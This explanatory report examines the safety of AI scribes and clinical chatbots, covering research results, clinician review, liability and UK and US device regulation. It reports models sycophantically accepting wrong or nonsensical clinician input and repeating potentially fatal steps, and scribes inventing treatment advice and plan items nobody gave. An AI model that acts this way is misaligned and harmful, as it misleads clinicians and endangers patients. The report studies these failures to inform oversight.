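Developers train models towards answers that people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests that made no sense. Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, for example, so a request to explain why one is safer than the other has no honest answer. The test used 50 such pairs of names, which the models could match correctly when asked directly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all older models, complied with all 50 requests. When the instructions allowed the models to refuse and prompted them to recall the relevant facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 for the right reason.

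A mistaken clinician is more likely to give a model a plausible but wrong opinion than to ask it for nonsense. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models 61 published case records, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning attached. They tested 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which have since been superseded.

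When the clinician's reasoning included the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average, though some of that gain was probably copying. When the reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models listed it less often, by 5.4 points on average. This drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting lost none.

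The misleading reasoning also contained harmful next steps, which expert clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could have led to death. Newer models repeated far fewer, with GPT-5 on high reasoning at 25.9% and Gemini 3 Pro on high reasoning at 11.1%. The repeated advice can also look like an independent second opinion, which makes it more persuasive than the clinician's own doubtful idea.

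In three of the models, accuracy recovered when the prompt said the clinician was unsure. A doctor who writes "I think it's fine to continue this tablet" may therefore get a worse answer than one who writes "I'm not sure whether to continue this tablet".

### Different answers to the same case

Models usually pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. Rewording the question also changes how likely each word is. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of wording by writing ten variants of each case, for example by adding an item of medical history that specialists agreed should not change the advice. Every model scored lower on the variants, but scores fell less for clinical tools that search medical sources before answering than for general models.

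Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times, and the results show how much a single answer can depend on chance. Averaged across models, the runs repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps that the clinician had introduced, but only 5.3% of these steps appeared in more than half of the runs. If two doctors each pasted in the same text once, one might see a dangerous suggestion and the other might not.

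In Wu and colleagues' tests, asking for a complete answer improved the advice of general models but worsened that of the clinical tools. This may be because the clinical tools already contain carefully written instructions.

### Accent, language and patient group

Speech recognition systems are trained on recordings and tend to do worse with voices that are rare in them. The Auditor General of Ontario says accents may cause errors in AI scribes. Supply Ontario asked suppliers to describe how they controlled bias but did not require test results, so its process did not measure how accents affect the accuracy of the approved products.

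Meijer and de Jong, two cardiologists in Amsterdam, describe transcription errors in Dutch in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026). Epic's built-in scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a sentence saying that the patient reported no fun. Errors this absurd are easy to spot, but mishearing one drug's name as another's is more dangerous. Evaluators in Ontario found that 12 of the 20 approved scribes had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

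Patients who need an interpreter face an additional risk, because AI scribes can carry the interpreter's errors into the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreting errors. The first scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the second carried 12. Of the ten errors in interpreting the patient's words, the first carried over eight and the second all ten. Of the ten in interpreting the clinician's words, the first carried over three and the second two. The difference is probably because the scribes could use the clinician's original words but depended on the interpreter for the patient's.

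A model can also give different advice for patients with the same clinical facts. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports that ChatGPT-4o's recommendations shifted when researchers changed the demographic labels in real, de-identified case reports. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* tested GPT-4o with questions designed to provoke bias, and graders found bias by age, ethnicity or diagnosis in about a third of the answers. The share rose to 55% when an answer counted as biased if at least one grader flagged it.

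By contrast, *Large language model bias auditing for periodontal diagnosis using an ambiguity-probe methodology* found no statistically significant demographic bias in GPT-4o or Gemini Pro when they diagnosed gum disease. Finding bias, or no bias, in one clinical task is therefore weak evidence about another. All three studies tested GPT-4o, which is no longer a current model.

### Output beyond the task

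An AI scribe is meant to record what happened in a visit, but its language model can also write medical advice, and the "plan" heading in a note makes this more likely. Meijer and de Jong once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note after a patient had described a history of cancer. The cardiologist had not given this advice, and the decision was not a cardiologist's to make. The two doctors saw documentation time fall by about 30% per outpatient visit, and they still recommend the scribe, provided that the clinician reads every line.

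In the Ontario tests, nine of the 20 scribes invented information and added items to the treatment plan, such as therapy referrals or blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Taylor and colleagues' examples include an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. The physician had not proposed this and rated its potential harm four out of five.

Fabricated advice differs from a fabricated fact because somebody may carry it out. If the note goes to a general practitioner, an invented recommendation for a blood test looks like a request from the specialist. The practice may order the test, and the patient may then need follow-up for a result that no clinician wanted.

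### Changes after a model update

An update can greatly change how many errors a tool makes, even when the underlying model stays the same. Asgari and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 with the same settings throughout their experiments, but changed the instructions and the steps for producing a note. With one set of instructions, 25 notes contained four major fabrications and 24 major omissions. A revised set told the model, among other things, to include important negative findings and always state whether the patient had allergies, and the counts fell to one major fabrication and ten major omissions.

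Another change that sounded just as sensible had the model first extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from that list. Major fabrications rose to 25 and major omissions to 47. A doctor using the product would still have seen notes in the usual format. The researchers found the problem and rejected the change only because clinicians had checked the notes sentence by sentence.

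A supplier can also change how much a model reasons before answering. In Lopez and colleagues' tests, misleading input from a clinician lowered GPT-5's diagnostic accuracy by 10.4 percentage points with no reasoning, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Reasoning takes time and money, so a supplier has a motive to reduce it.

Newer models are better in many respects, but an update may not improve everything. GPT-5 resisted mistaken clinicians far better than GPT-4o did. But Respan reports that in a follow-up study, GPT-5 accepted planted false details in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

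Outside researchers often cannot tell which version of a product they are testing. None of the three scribes in Fox and colleagues' study supplied a version identifier, so the researchers could record only the dates they generated the notes. During Wu and colleagues' manual tests, one supplier said its system was being updated and asked for a retest. None of these studies followed a single product in clinical use through an update, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

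### Which failures a single output can reveal

| Failure | What a reader of one output needs to find it | What only a set of outputs can show |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The conversation, the record or the cited source | How often it happens, and in which parts of a note |
| Omission | The conversation, or an independent view of what the answer should contain | Whether a product regularly drops the same kind of detail |
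| Wrong attribution or lost negation | The conversation | Whether particular phrases or speakers cause it |
| Output beyond the task | Knowledge of what the clinician asked for or decided | How often it happens |
| Sycophancy | The correct answer, which exposes the mistake but not its cause | Whether the answer changes with the clinician's stated view |
| Different answers to the same case | Cannot be found | Variation across repeated and reworded questions |
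| Uneven performance | Cannot be found | Differences between accents, languages or patient groups |
| Change after an update | Cannot be found | Differences between outputs from before and after |

The first four failures produce errors in the text, but a reader may need other information to detect them. If a note omits an allergy the patient mentioned, a clinician who has just left the consultation can remember it and notice the omission. A colleague who reads the note a month later wouldn't have that memory, and nothing in the text would look wrong.

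Sycophancy is harder to detect than the wrong answers it produces. If a chatbot wrongly agrees with a doctor that a tablet is safe to continue, a pharmacist may catch the error. But to learn that the doctor's wording caused it, somebody would have to ask the chatbot again without including the doctor's opinion.

In the last three failures, each answer may look acceptable on its own. A hospital that runs an approved scribe could look for these failures by comparing notes across clinics, languages and dates, if it keeps enough of them. When 50 doctors use personal chatbot accounts, their questions and answers are stored in 50 separate histories that nobody at the hospital can compare.

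## Clinician review and responsibility for errors

The MHRA's view of summarising scribes and the approval rules in English hospitals both assume that a clinician will check what the model writes. Suppliers rely on this check too. Satya Raghuvanshi of Accurx, which sells a scribe, says in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that clinicians review and sign off every note before it reaches the record. When a clinician uses a personal chatbot account, their own review may be the only check.

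### What the reviewer has to notice

A reviewer can catch a false statement by comparing the sentence on the screen with what happened in the room. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to remember a fact and notice that it is missing, with nothing on the screen as a reminder. A doctor who signs 15 notes at the end of a clinic may no longer remember which patient mentioned a penicillin allergy. Medical Protection's *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues* raises the problem that some of the missing information was never audible. The clinician has to add a wince or a tremor from memory.

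Review removes many errors. *For the record* cites research in which review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition errors are often misheard words that look odd, while a language model's errors tend to read smoothly.

People also miss many omissions when they have the source in front of them. Fox and colleagues collected the published figures on how well people detect omissions. In one study, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of the omissions. In another, 12 radiologists found between 42% and 92% of the missing words that they could detect from the report alone.

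Advice requires a different kind of check, because the reviewer has to know the right answer or look it up. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 case report from perioperative medicine, shows how this check can fail. A patient was taking a low dose of a blood thinner to prevent clots, but the medical team did not tell ChatGPT that the dose was preventive, and it cited studies of patients on full treatment doses. The team concluded that the patient should continue the drug and did not need a filter in the main abdominal vein to stop clots reaching the lungs. A consulting team then noticed the mismatch in doses. The advice would have looked reasonable to anyone who did not know which dose the patients in the studies had taken.

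Clinicians have the most trouble spotting such a mismatch on questions outside their field. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than their colleagues do. People also defer to the software more when its output is harder to verify.

### How long reviewers spend, and what they change

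In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. They appear to spend less time in real clinics. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a primary care study, reports that revising the draft took 15.2% of the consultation's length, or about a minute and a half for a ten-minute appointment. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading all 248 drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds per note.

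The emergency doctors typically added 50 words to a draft and deleted none. The additions may have been examination findings or reasoning that nobody had said aloud. The doctors may have deleted nothing because the drafts contained little that was false, or because they did not notice what was false.

Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes from the pilot in California. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as the scribe wrote them. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of this variation reflects specialty, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed far more than family doctors (medians of 34.4% and 8.3%). The share of words changed is a poor measure of how well somebody has checked a note, because an unedited note may have been read carefully and found correct, and correcting a dangerous dose may take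 only one word.

Clinicians seem to concentrate on the riskier parts of AI-drafted notes. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that they edit the assessment and plan most heavily. Some use the AI scribe only for the sections they trust it to write.

### Experiments with wrong output

Automation bias long predates language models, and researchers usually test for it by deliberately giving people wrong advice. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area, in an experiment summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all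 four. Of the physicians, 90% called the drafts trustworthy.

Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in this experiment caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each, whereas AI checkers are much worse at finding omissions than factual errors. The physicians' results are some evidence against the idea that people are especially likely to overlook missing information. However, these physicians had the patient's message in front of them and did not have to remember a conversation.

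*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of diagnostic reasoning. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

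Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the flawed group may never have seen the errors.

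If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice the average drop. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show that the physicians would have done better without a chatbot. Part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone. They then saw the answer of a model that searches medical sources, judged whether its citations supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

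The harm occurred mostly when a wrong answer appeared to have a supporting source. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. When physicians thought none of the citations supported the model, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%). When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). These groups are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so someone already persuaded by an answer may have rated its sources more favorably. Still, the result is a reason for caution with literature-search chatbots, whose main attraction is their citations. Those citations help only if the clinician opens them and checks that they apply to the patient.

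The largest effects come from an experiment that did not use a language model. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%. The share for very experienced readers fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

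Evidence from real care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. The physicians were clearly not copying the chatbot wholesale. But comparing whole sets of notes could easily miss a few cases in which a physician followed a bad suggestion, which is what review is meant to prevent.

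### A worked example: the same model, twice as many bad notes

In this invented example, an AI scribe writes 1,000 notes, 30 of which contain an important error. Clinicians catch 80% of the flawed notes, so they correct 24 and file 6 with errors. After some months of mostly good notes, they trust the scribe more, read faster and catch only 60%. They now correct 18 of every 30 flawed notes and file 12, although the model has not changed.

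| Notes with an important error, per 1,000 | Share that clinicians catch | Bad notes filed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 6 |
| 30 | 60% | 12 |
| 15 | 60% | 6 |
| 15 | One-third | 10 |

In the third row, a better model makes half as many errors, but less attentive clinicians file as many bad notes as attentive ones did with the old model. The last row uses roughly the catch rate from Biro and colleagues' experiment, and more errors stay in the record than with the old model under careful review. Clinicians using a more accurate model also see fewer mistakes that would remind them it can be wrong.

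Corrections fall from 24 to 18 as review gets worse, so a hospital that tracked only the number of corrections would think the scribe had improved. To tell the difference, someone has to check a sample of signed notes against the recordings. Accurx says it reviews a random sample of its scribe's notes each month.

In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe supplier Heidi, argues that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, rather than regulation. Training probably helps, but the physicians in the Pakistan trial had 20 hours of it and the flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. Heidi also has a commercial interest in a solution that requires more work from clinicians and little from suppliers.

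Software can also point reviewers to likely errors. *CARE* (2026) tested this with three clinicians, who reviewed AI summaries with and without flags for possible omissions and invented content. When flags were available, they covered 56.7% of the true omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3%. The combined 79% counts a flagged omission as found even if the clinician ignored the flag. The researchers did not record whether clinicians accepted each flag, and no clinician scored the final summaries. Flags could also create a new form of automation bias, in which reviewers stop checking unflagged sentences.

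### Who answers for a missed error

Professional regulators place responsibility on the clinician who uses the tool. Ahpra, which regulates health practitioners in Australia, says they remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use and must apply their own judgement to AI output. It also advises them to ask their indemnity provider if they are unsure whether a tool is covered. In 2024, the US Federation of State Medical Boards held physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI and accountable for resulting harm. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI. A doctor who uses an unapproved tool has the same responsibility, and may also have broken the employer's rules or breached patient confidentiality.

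In England, a patient harmed by hospital care normally claims compensation from the hospital, not the individual doctor. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, confirms that its indemnity schemes cover the full range of NHS clinical services, including care that involves AI. If the doctor in the earlier example follows a chatbot's advice and sends the patient home on a harmful kidney tablet, the hospital will probably still have to answer the claim. English employers are generally liable for an employee's negligence in the course of their work, even when the employee has broken an internal rule.

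This protects the patient's compensation more than it protects the doctor, who could still face disciplinary action or a General Medical Council investigation. NHS indemnity does not pay for the doctor's defence in either, which is one reason doctors also join organisations such as Medical Protection. In private practice, and for many doctors in the United States, the individual's own insurance matters more. *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, describes the legal position and lists unresolved problems, including insurance policies that do not mention AI and uncertainty about the standard of care, meaning what a court would expect of a reasonably careful clinician using these tools.

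A patient cannot sue the model, because AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. Suing the supplier is possible but difficult. NHS Resolution notes that the manufacturer may be liable under product liability law if an AI system's failure or malfunction causes harm. An AI scribe that invents an examination finding is running as built, so the parties could argue about whether it malfunctioned. The supplier could add that its instructions told the clinician to check every note. British product liability law dates from 1987, and whether it covers software on its own as a product is unsettled. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law.

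A hospital can also negotiate a contract that makes the supplier bear some of the cost, while a doctor who opens a personal account accepts the supplier's terms. The MHRA's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare received 761 responses to its call for evidence. Browne Jacobson reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents, depending on the group, called the legal framework for liability insufficient or saw significant gaps in it.

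### Whether the duty is fair

There is a good case for making clinicians responsible. The clinician was in the room and is often the only person who can say whether the patient denied chest pain. Doctors already sign letters that secretaries type and notes that students draft, and they are responsible for the contents. Meijer and de Jong, who use a scribe in their own cardiology clinic, accept that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed". If signing carried no responsibility, busy clinicians would have less reason to read the draft, and more errors would reach the record. Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England and the commission's deputy chair, says patients also want somebody to be accountable.

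The objection is that clinicians end up answering for decisions that other people made. The supplier chooses the model, decides when to update it and designs the screen where the clinician reads the note. The hospital decides how many patients to book into a clinic. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a legal article from 2021, explains that heavy workload and time pressure make automation bias more likely, and that no known measure reliably removes it. An organisation that relies on review in those conditions can predict that some errors will get through, even if every clinician is conscientious. Doctors quoted by BMJ Group also complain that the MHRA's position on scribes relies on them to judge products they have not been trained to assess.

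The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published its recommendations in September. Sarah Townley, deputy medical director at Medical Protection, says it recognised the risk of clinicians becoming a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. She agrees with its view that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage, but told Healthcare Management that she was disappointed it made no specific recommendations on product liability law. Medical Protection defends doctors against claims, so it would benefit if suppliers paid more of them. Suppliers benefit from a rule that treats a note as the clinician's own once the clinician signs it.

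The 2021 article proposes no-fault compensation, which pays injured patients without requiring them to prove that an individual was careless. Patients would not have to argue about who should have noticed the error. However, suppliers would have little reason to make errors rarer or easier to spot unless they paid into the scheme according to how much harm their products caused.

The argument about imposed risk is weaker for an unapproved tool, because the doctor chose it and could have looked up the drug in an approved reference. It is reasonable to hold that doctor responsible for failing to check a dose. But the supplier designed a product that gives wrong advice in confident prose, and the hospital may have left staff without a usable alternative. The doctor also reviews the output under worse conditions than a colleague with an approved scribe, because the doctor has no training in the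 tool and nobody else checks samples of its output.

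## When a scribe or chatbot counts as a medical device

Medical device law places duties on manufacturers, so it could take some of the burden off the clinicians who check a product's output. In Great Britain, whether a product counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its manufacturer intends it to do. Two products built on the same language model, and prone to the same errors, can therefore have different legal status.

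### The intended-purpose test

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover instruments, software and other articles whose intended purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published guidance on how this definition applies to scribes. The guidance sets out the regulator's current thinking and is not law.

The test starts with the manufacturer's claims, including those on websites and in sales presentations. It then covers what the product does, how its features are presented, and what a reasonable user would expect from it. If the claims or features indicate a medical purpose, the product is a device, and the last step is to determine its risk class.

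A product is not a medical device just because it contains a language model or is used in a hospital. The MHRA gives the example of software that only displays a medical text, which is not a device. A doctor may use the text to reach a diagnosis, but still relies on their own knowledge.

One practical reason to base the law on a tool's stated purpose is that a regulator can judge evidence only against a particular use. A scribe that is accurate enough to draft a letter may not be accurate enough to choose a drug. If classification depended only on how a tool was used, a word processor would become a medical device whenever a doctor typed a diagnosis into it. The drawback of relying on stated purpose is that a product's regulation depends on a description its manufacturer writes.

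### The MHRA's examples

The guidance describes a scribe that only summarises a consultation, for a clinician to review and correct before saving. The MHRA treats this as administrative help and does not class the scribe as a medical device, provided that the manufacturer does not intend it to add suggestions or other information that nobody discussed.

A second scribe uses identical software, but it is a device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". The manufacturer could presumably take it out of device law by dropping the claim.

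In the next example, the manufacturer describes the product as a documentation aid, with a disclaimer that it offers no clinical suggestions. But users can ask for "generated insights", which may include diagnoses or treatments, and the sales material discusses this feature. The product is a medical device even if a particular clinician never asks for an insight.

The last example is an agent that saves its transcript to the patient record without review, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. It is a device because it makes decisions that a clinician would otherwise make. The law firm Bristows, in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, thinks that saving notes without a clinician's review would probably be enough on its own to make a tool a device, though the MHRA does not confirm this.

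Whether a scribe counts as a medical device can depend on what was said in the consultation. A scribe can suggest the clinical code for asthma and remain outside device law if somebody mentioned asthma. The MHRA's reasoning does not extend to a scribe that deduces asthma from a description of wheezing. A scribe can also remain outside device law when it puts information from the consultation into draft orders for the clinician to confirm. Epic's built-in scribe, which queues orders, seems to fit that description if the clinician named the tests, but not if the software chose them.

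### Disclaimers, misuse and new features

A supplier cannot avoid regulation by writing "this product is not for diagnosis" on a website that elsewhere promises help with diagnosis. The MHRA regards warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk. It expects manufacturers to deal with foreseeable misuse through design first, then through other protective measures, and only then through warnings.

Suppose a doctor types "what else could be causing this?" into a scribe's text box for editing notes, and the scribe lists three diagnoses. By the MHRA's reasoning, neither the doctor's question nor a diagnosis the model adds unprompted would in itself give the scribe a new intended purpose. The manufacturer should still design the scribe to behave consistently with its stated purpose. NHS England warns that users may unintentionally use a scribe beyond that purpose, and it requires suppliers on its registry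 to have safeguards against this.

The consequences for a supplier that ignores the MHRA's expectations are less clear. Bristows points out that the regulator has no jurisdiction over software that is not a device. The MHRA might treat a failure to restrict the product as an implied medical claim, which would bring the product under device law. Or the supplier might fail to meet the NHS's clinical risk standard and lose the right to supply NHS organisations. Neither outcome would affect a company that sells personal accounts for general use and makes no medical claims.

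Under Britain's rule on unintended outputs, the items that scribes in the Ontario tests added to treatment plans would not by themselves have made those scribes medical devices. A deliberate treatment suggestion triggers regulation, but an accidental one in the same part of the note may not, even though the manufacturer is less likely to have tested whether it is good advice.

A scribe can also become a medical device after a hospital has bought it. Manufacturers can add functions quickly because the underlying models are flexible, and the MHRA tells them to reconsider a product's status with every change. A new "insights" button is easy to spot, but a hospital might not notice if a model update made a scribe more likely to include follow-up advice in its notes. The manufacturer could also describe that advice as an unintended output.

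At a workshop in February 2026, regulators, clinicians and companies struggled to say exactly when help with documentation becomes help with decisions. One of the cases they discussed was the scribe made by Tortus. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* summarises the participants' views without adopting them as policy.

They also thought that "You have this disease" sounded more like a device's output than "You may have this disease". A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on softer wording, because under the MHRA's classification guidance even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis if the product is for the general public.

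### What changed in July 2026

The MHRA's guidance reversed the position the NHS had taken for more than a year. In April 2025, NHS England advised that products that only transcribe speech were probably not medical devices, but that those using generative AI to summarise it "likely would qualify as a medical device" (HTN, *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption*, 2025). SSLMCs, which advises GP practices, says that by June 2025 NHS England required any scribe that summarised consultations to have at least Class I status, the lowest risk class. Suppliers also needed Class I registration to join the national registry.

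NHS England has now removed its account of device law from its guidance and asks for MHRA registration only where it applies. York (2026), in *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology Guidance 2026*, describes this as a significant narrowing of what counts as a device. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, stresses in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) that the law is the same and calls the earlier classification a cautious, interim position. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Parliament did not change the definition, but a summarising scribe that needed Class I registration to join the registry in June no longer needed it in August.

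The old requirement may have had less effect than its wording implied. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of products on the market in November 2025, found 118 AI scribes. Only nine claimed Class I status, and the review definitively found six of those on the MHRA's register. Only 46 of the 118 were clearly available in the UK or the NHS, so not all were competing for NHS contracts. But a GP choosing a scribe from a web search would often have struggled to find out whether it met the rule.

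### The dispute over summaries

The Royal College of Physicians objects that AI scribes do more than transcribe speech. It calls them "inference machines" because producing a summary involves selecting which information is important enough to keep. If a doctor relies on the summary to choose a treatment, the software has influenced the decision even though it never recommended anything.

This is a fair description of how the software works. An omitted allergy can change a prescription, just as a bad suggestion can, and omissions made up most of the major errors in the GPT-4 notes that Asgari and colleagues checked. The MHRA answers that software can produce a clinically useful document without having a medical purpose. It compares a consultation summary to the minutes of a meeting between clinical experts. The MHRA's position follows from the legal definition, but it does not make the summary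 any safer, and the college objects partly to the definition itself.

The college also complains that similar products may face different rules because of how companies market them, as with the MHRA's two identical scribes. A supplier can avoid device regulation by describing its product modestly, even if it sells the same software as a competitor that makes bolder claims. This discourages exaggerated advertising, but patients face the same risk from either product.

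Anne Kinderlerer, the college's clinical digital health lead, warns that a serious failure could damage public confidence and lead to stricter rules. The college expects clinicians and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility for errors now that device law covers fewer suppliers.

The main argument for the guidance is that regulation should be proportionate to risk. The MHRA says organisations and suppliers had asked for clarity, and that a clear boundary will speed up the use of lower-risk tools that give clinicians more time with patients (Health Business, *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*). techUK argues that a scribe should not face the same requirements as an algorithm that reads diagnostic scans. But device law already separates such products into risk classes, so this argument is a better case for light regulation of scribes than for none.

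techUK also notes that hospitals remain free to demand device status when they buy. That gives a cautious hospital some protection, though a supplier whose product has no medical purpose may be unable to offer a device version without changing its claims. It does nothing about a scribe that a doctor downloads alone.

### A differential diagnosis from a consumer chatbot

A doctor might type a patient's symptoms into an ordinary chatbot and ask for a differential diagnosis. The chatbot might then seem to be acting as a medical device, because diagnosis is one of the purposes listed in the legal definition.

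Whether a product counts as a medical device depends first on the company's claims, not the doctor's request. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the MHRA takes the view that a model is unlikely to be a device if its developer directs it only towards general purposes and makes no medical claims. The 2026 guidance is about scribes, but its reasoning on misuse suggests the same conclusion. A doctor's use of a general product for a medical task does not by itself change what the company intended.

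The chatbot is therefore probably not a medical device, so its maker does not have to show the MHRA that its diagnoses are accurate, no matter how many doctors ask for them.

The chatbot could count as a medical device if the company advertised it as a way to diagnose illness or built a feature for that purpose. Advice in the terms of use to consult a doctor would not cancel such a claim. But a company may know that people ask its chatbot medical questions without promoting it for that use, and the guidance does not specify how much that knowledge counts.

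*Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026) describes a planned review of health chatbots by Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which was still deciding the scope in July. If a chatbot has medical device functions, its supplier would have to disable them or register the product.

Harradine's slides also cite a study in which language models alone identified the right condition in 95% of cases, while people using them identified relevant conditions in less than 35%. The gap suggests that a regulator should test how people use a chatbot as well as the chatbot's own answers, although the study did not examine clinicians' consultations.

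Stricter rules for medical products could also push users toward unregulated tools. Participants in the MHRA's workshop worried that if manufacturers restricted regulated tools to their approved uses, patients would turn to general chatbots that answered everything. They recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. Clinicians could make the same switch, particularly if an approved tool refused a question that a chatbot on their personal account would answer.

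### Chatbots made for clinicians

A chatbot made for clinicians is harder to describe as a general product. The MHRA considers a model likely to be a medical device if its developer has adapted it for specifically medical purposes or directed it towards them. A company that checks medical licences at sign-up and advertises help with diagnosis would struggle to argue that it did not intend its chatbot for a medical purpose.

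A professional audience does not by itself determine whether software is a medical device. Software may fall outside device law if it exists only to provide reference information and clinicians rely on their own knowledge to make the decision. A chatbot that finds the relevant paragraph of a kidney guideline resembles a digital textbook, but one that reads a patient's blood results and recommends stopping a tablet does more than provide reference information. The same chatbot may do both, depending on the question.

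The MHRA also considers whether the clinician can see the reasoning. One example it gives of a device is software that drafts a report and suggests diagnoses with little or no explanation, so the clinician has to rely on the output. A chatbot that shows its sources is easier to defend as a reference tool. But the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues suggests that citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

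### The United States

In American law, software intended for professionals can more easily avoid regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the first bars the software from analysing medical images or signals from certain diagnostic equipment, and the second limits it to displaying or analysing medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.

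Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the other two. The software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and the professional must be able to review the basis for them independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software when making a diagnosis or treatment decision.

On 6 January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions. The earlier version expected software to offer several options for the clinician to choose from. The agency now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support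 (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the agency softened its position on single recommendations but kept the same overall approach.

A tool that gives doctors a differential diagnosis can qualify for the exclusion, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. Software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can too, but it becomes a device if it predicts an imminent event. An American chatbot for clinicians could therefore openly claim to offer diagnoses without being regulated as a device, whereas the same claim in Britain would probably make it one.

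The condition about independent review is the hardest for a language model to meet. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* advises developers to consider whether clinicians have enough access to the training data to review the basis for a recommendation. A chatbot can cite a trial, but the citation does not show how the model got from the trial to its advice for a particular patient.

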